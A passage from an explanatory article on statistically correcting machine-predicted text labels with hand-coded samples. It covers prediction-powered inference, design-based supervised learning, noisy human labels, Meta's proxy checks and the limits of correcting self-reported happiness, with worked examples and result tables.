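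Bad predictions don't bias the corrected estimate, but they can make it less precise than hand-coding alone. If the model in the example had guessed at random, the margin would have been 9.4 points instead of 6.5. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's contribution by a number it calculates from the data. A value of 1 gives the original correction, and 0 gives the estimate from hand-coding alone.

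Researchers must keep the hand-coded texts out of the model's training, as in any held-out test. Otherwise the confidence intervals will be too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains.

It helps to decide in advance how many texts to code by hand. To get a margin of 3 points, the researchers in the example would need about 730, or about 930 without the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this calculation. Researchers who count machine labels as gold-standard labels will choose a sample that is too small.

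### Why the sample has to be random

Checking only the texts that the model flagged can badly distort the corrected estimate. In the example, the model flags 4,000 texts and is wrong about 1,200 of them, or 30%. If coders checked 200 flagged texts, they would find a human rate 30 points below the model's. Subtracting those 30 points from the model's overall rate of 40% would give an estimate of 10% instead of 32%. The coders would also never see the 400 positive texts that the model missed.

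Researchers can still check a larger share of the flagged texts than of the others, as long as every text has a known chance of selection. Suppose they randomly choose 200 of the 4,000 flagged texts and 60 of the 6,000 others. Each flagged text in the sample then represents 20 texts, and each of the others represents 100. If coders find 60 false positives and 4 false negatives, the estimated totals are 60 × 20 = 1,200 false positives and 4 × 100 = 400 false negatives. The difference is 800 texts, or 8 percentage points, which should be subtracted from the flagged share.

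Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, applies this weighting to each text. A text that nobody coded keeps the model's prediction. A hand-coded one gets:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Suppose the model gives a text a 0.7 probability of being positive, the text has a 2% chance of being selected for human labeling, and a human would label it negative, or 0. If it isn't selected, its corrected label is 0.7. If it is, its corrected label is 0.7 − 0.7/0.02 = −34.3. Although this value is far outside the range from 0 to 1, the average over the random selection is 0.98 × 0.7 − 0.02 × 34.3 = 0, which equals the human label. The researcher then uses the corrected labels as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

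Egami and colleagues report low bias in 18 text-classification tasks, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Their method doesn't help someone who needs the correct label for each document. It also assumes that all the documents are available at the start, so a correction estimated on last year's texts might not suit this year's.

### When the human labels are wrong

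All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. If 40% of the 10,000 texts really are positive but the coders miss one positive text in five, they will find 40% × 0.8 = 32%. The correction then replaces the model's correct figure of 40% with an incorrect 32%. The data would look exactly the same if the coders were right and the true figure were 32%.

In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) measured how much this can matter. They used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked how being logged in relates to the chance that a comment contains a personal attack. To get a reference value, they used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each comment's label from the ratings of one panel of online workers. They then simulated a study 200 times. In each run, a simple text classifier labelled every comment, workers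 from outside the reference panel labelled a random 10%, and about a quarter of those also got an adjudicated label.

| Method | Average coefficient (reference: −1.42) | 95% intervals containing the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | −1.03 | 0% |
| Standard correction, using the majority of two workers | −1.09 | 0% |
| Standard correction, using only adjudicated labels | −1.42 | 93.5% |
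| Chew and Williams's method | −1.41 | 97.5% |

The odds of a personal attack were 76% lower when the writer was logged in, according to the reference value. The standard correction removed little of the classifier's bias when it used the ordinary workers' labels. It estimated that the odds were 66% lower, and its interval excluded the reference value in all 200 runs.

An estimate of an overall percentage can be accurate even when comparisons are badly wrong. In the mildest of three simulations with invented data, the standard correction estimated the overall share of positive cases to within about 0.1 percentage points on average, because mistaken yeses and noes almost cancelled out. Yet every method that relied on unadjudicated labels underestimated the regression coefficient by at least 40%. A majority vote didn't help much, because both coders tended to misjudge the same difficult items.

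Chew and Williams's repair uses two layers of correction:

1. A program labels every item.
2. Ordinary coders label a random sample of items.
3. An adjudicator, such as an expert, decides the correct label for a random part of that sample.
4. A model learns to predict the adjudicator's decision from the coders' labels and other information, and the adjudicated items correct its predictions.
5. These improved labels then correct the program's labels for the full collection.

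Both corrections use the formula from design-based supervised learning, so the researchers must know each item's chance of selection at both stages. They can send the adjudicator a larger share of the items on which the coders disagreed, but they must also send some on which the coders agreed, or they will miss the mistakes that coders share.

Discarding the unadjudicated labels also gives a valid answer, as the table shows, but the two-layer method can be more precise. Its typical error was 10% to 17% smaller when the ordinary labels were informative and about the same when they were poor.

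The method still assumes that the adjudicator is right, and Chew and Williams acknowledge that it passes on any bias in the adjudicator's decisions. Their reference value for Wikipedia also came from online workers, so the simulation tests whether the method recovers those workers' judgement. It doesn't test whether the workers understood what a personal attack is.

### Which fault to look for first

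A correction that suits one fault can hide another. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a set of checks that they built at Meta, the owner of Facebook, for deciding whether a proxy needs correcting and how. The checks have four levels:

| Level | Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with true outcomes resemble the whole population? | Reweight them, or collect better ones |
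| Unit | Does the proxy match the true outcome for individual cases? | Remove a steady bias or recalibrate; replace a proxy that ranks cases badly |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the right average or difference? | Apply prediction-powered inference |
| Domain | Does the relationship hold across times, places or experiments? | Learn a correction from past settings, or widen the interval |

The first level comes first because every later check uses the same cases. In one application, Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging service were involved in scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a queue with too many suspicious accounts. The experts' labels put the share at 31.9%. After reweighting to resemble the whole service, it was 3.0%. (Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential information, but says that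 the overall pattern is unchanged.)

Meta rejected three candidate proxies, one based on human review and two on language models. In the reweighted data, they caught only 17% to 32% of the scams. Applying prediction-powered inference to the first proxy without reweighting gave 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted estimate of 3.0%. Even the reweighted estimate is uncertain, because a few accounts carried much of the weight.

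A proxy can also be good enough for a decision even if it predicts individual cases poorly. Meta's experiments sometimes affect whether customers fail to pay, but that takes more than 60 days to find out, so Meta uses a model to predict it immediately. The model's predictions for individual cases were imprecise. Across 27 comparisons from past experiments, however, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects and were in the right direction in 23 comparisons. Meta now uses the model to decide whether a change helps or harms, but not to estimate by how much. That seems reasonable if the effects in the other four comparisons were small, but Darmon and colleagues don't report whether they were.

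Correcting a proxy that is already accurate provably makes the estimate worse, because the correction adds random error from a small sample without removing any bias. It is therefore a good idea to test a proxy before correcting it, although a test on a small sample can miss a bias that matters.

The fourth level is the hardest to check because it concerns cases whose true outcomes haven't arrived yet. Until then, a monitoring system can watch for changes in the inputs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes added. The system always detected changes that affected the transactions' recorded features, but never detected changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Similarly, if people began to write "lol" when they were miserable as often as they used to write it when amused,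 counting the word wouldn't reveal the change.

### How far correction can go for happiness

Suppose the 10,000 texts are the posts of 10,000 residents of a city, and a model rates 40% of the residents as satisfied with their lives. Researchers survey 200 residents chosen at random. The model also rates 40% of this group as satisfied, but only 32% say they are. If all 200 answer, the corrected figure of 32% is a sound estimate of how many residents would say they are satisfied. If people overstate their happiness after a breakup, as Andreoni and colleagues' participants expected to, the corrected figure includes the overstatement, and so do the predictions of models trained on survey answers.

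Researchers can reduce some errors in self-reports. Asking people several times averages out passing moods, and calibration questions help adjust for people who habitually choose high numbers. But Chew and Williams's correction requires an adjudicator who can overrule the first answer, and no one can do that for a person's report of their own happiness.

Researchers can correct a biased measure without a gold standard if they have other signals that depend on the true quantity but not on the source of the bias. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reported losses from natural disasters, which can vary with a county's ability to collect data as well as with the damage. Sensor readings don't depend on that ability. The method compares places where such signals indicate similar damage, and attributes the remaining difference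 in reported losses to reporting. The researchers had no record of the true losses to check the real-world result against.

For happiness, the signal might be a hormone level, which doesn't depend on how someone uses a scale from 0 to 10. But, as with brain scans, researchers could only confirm that it tracks happiness by comparing it with people's own reports.
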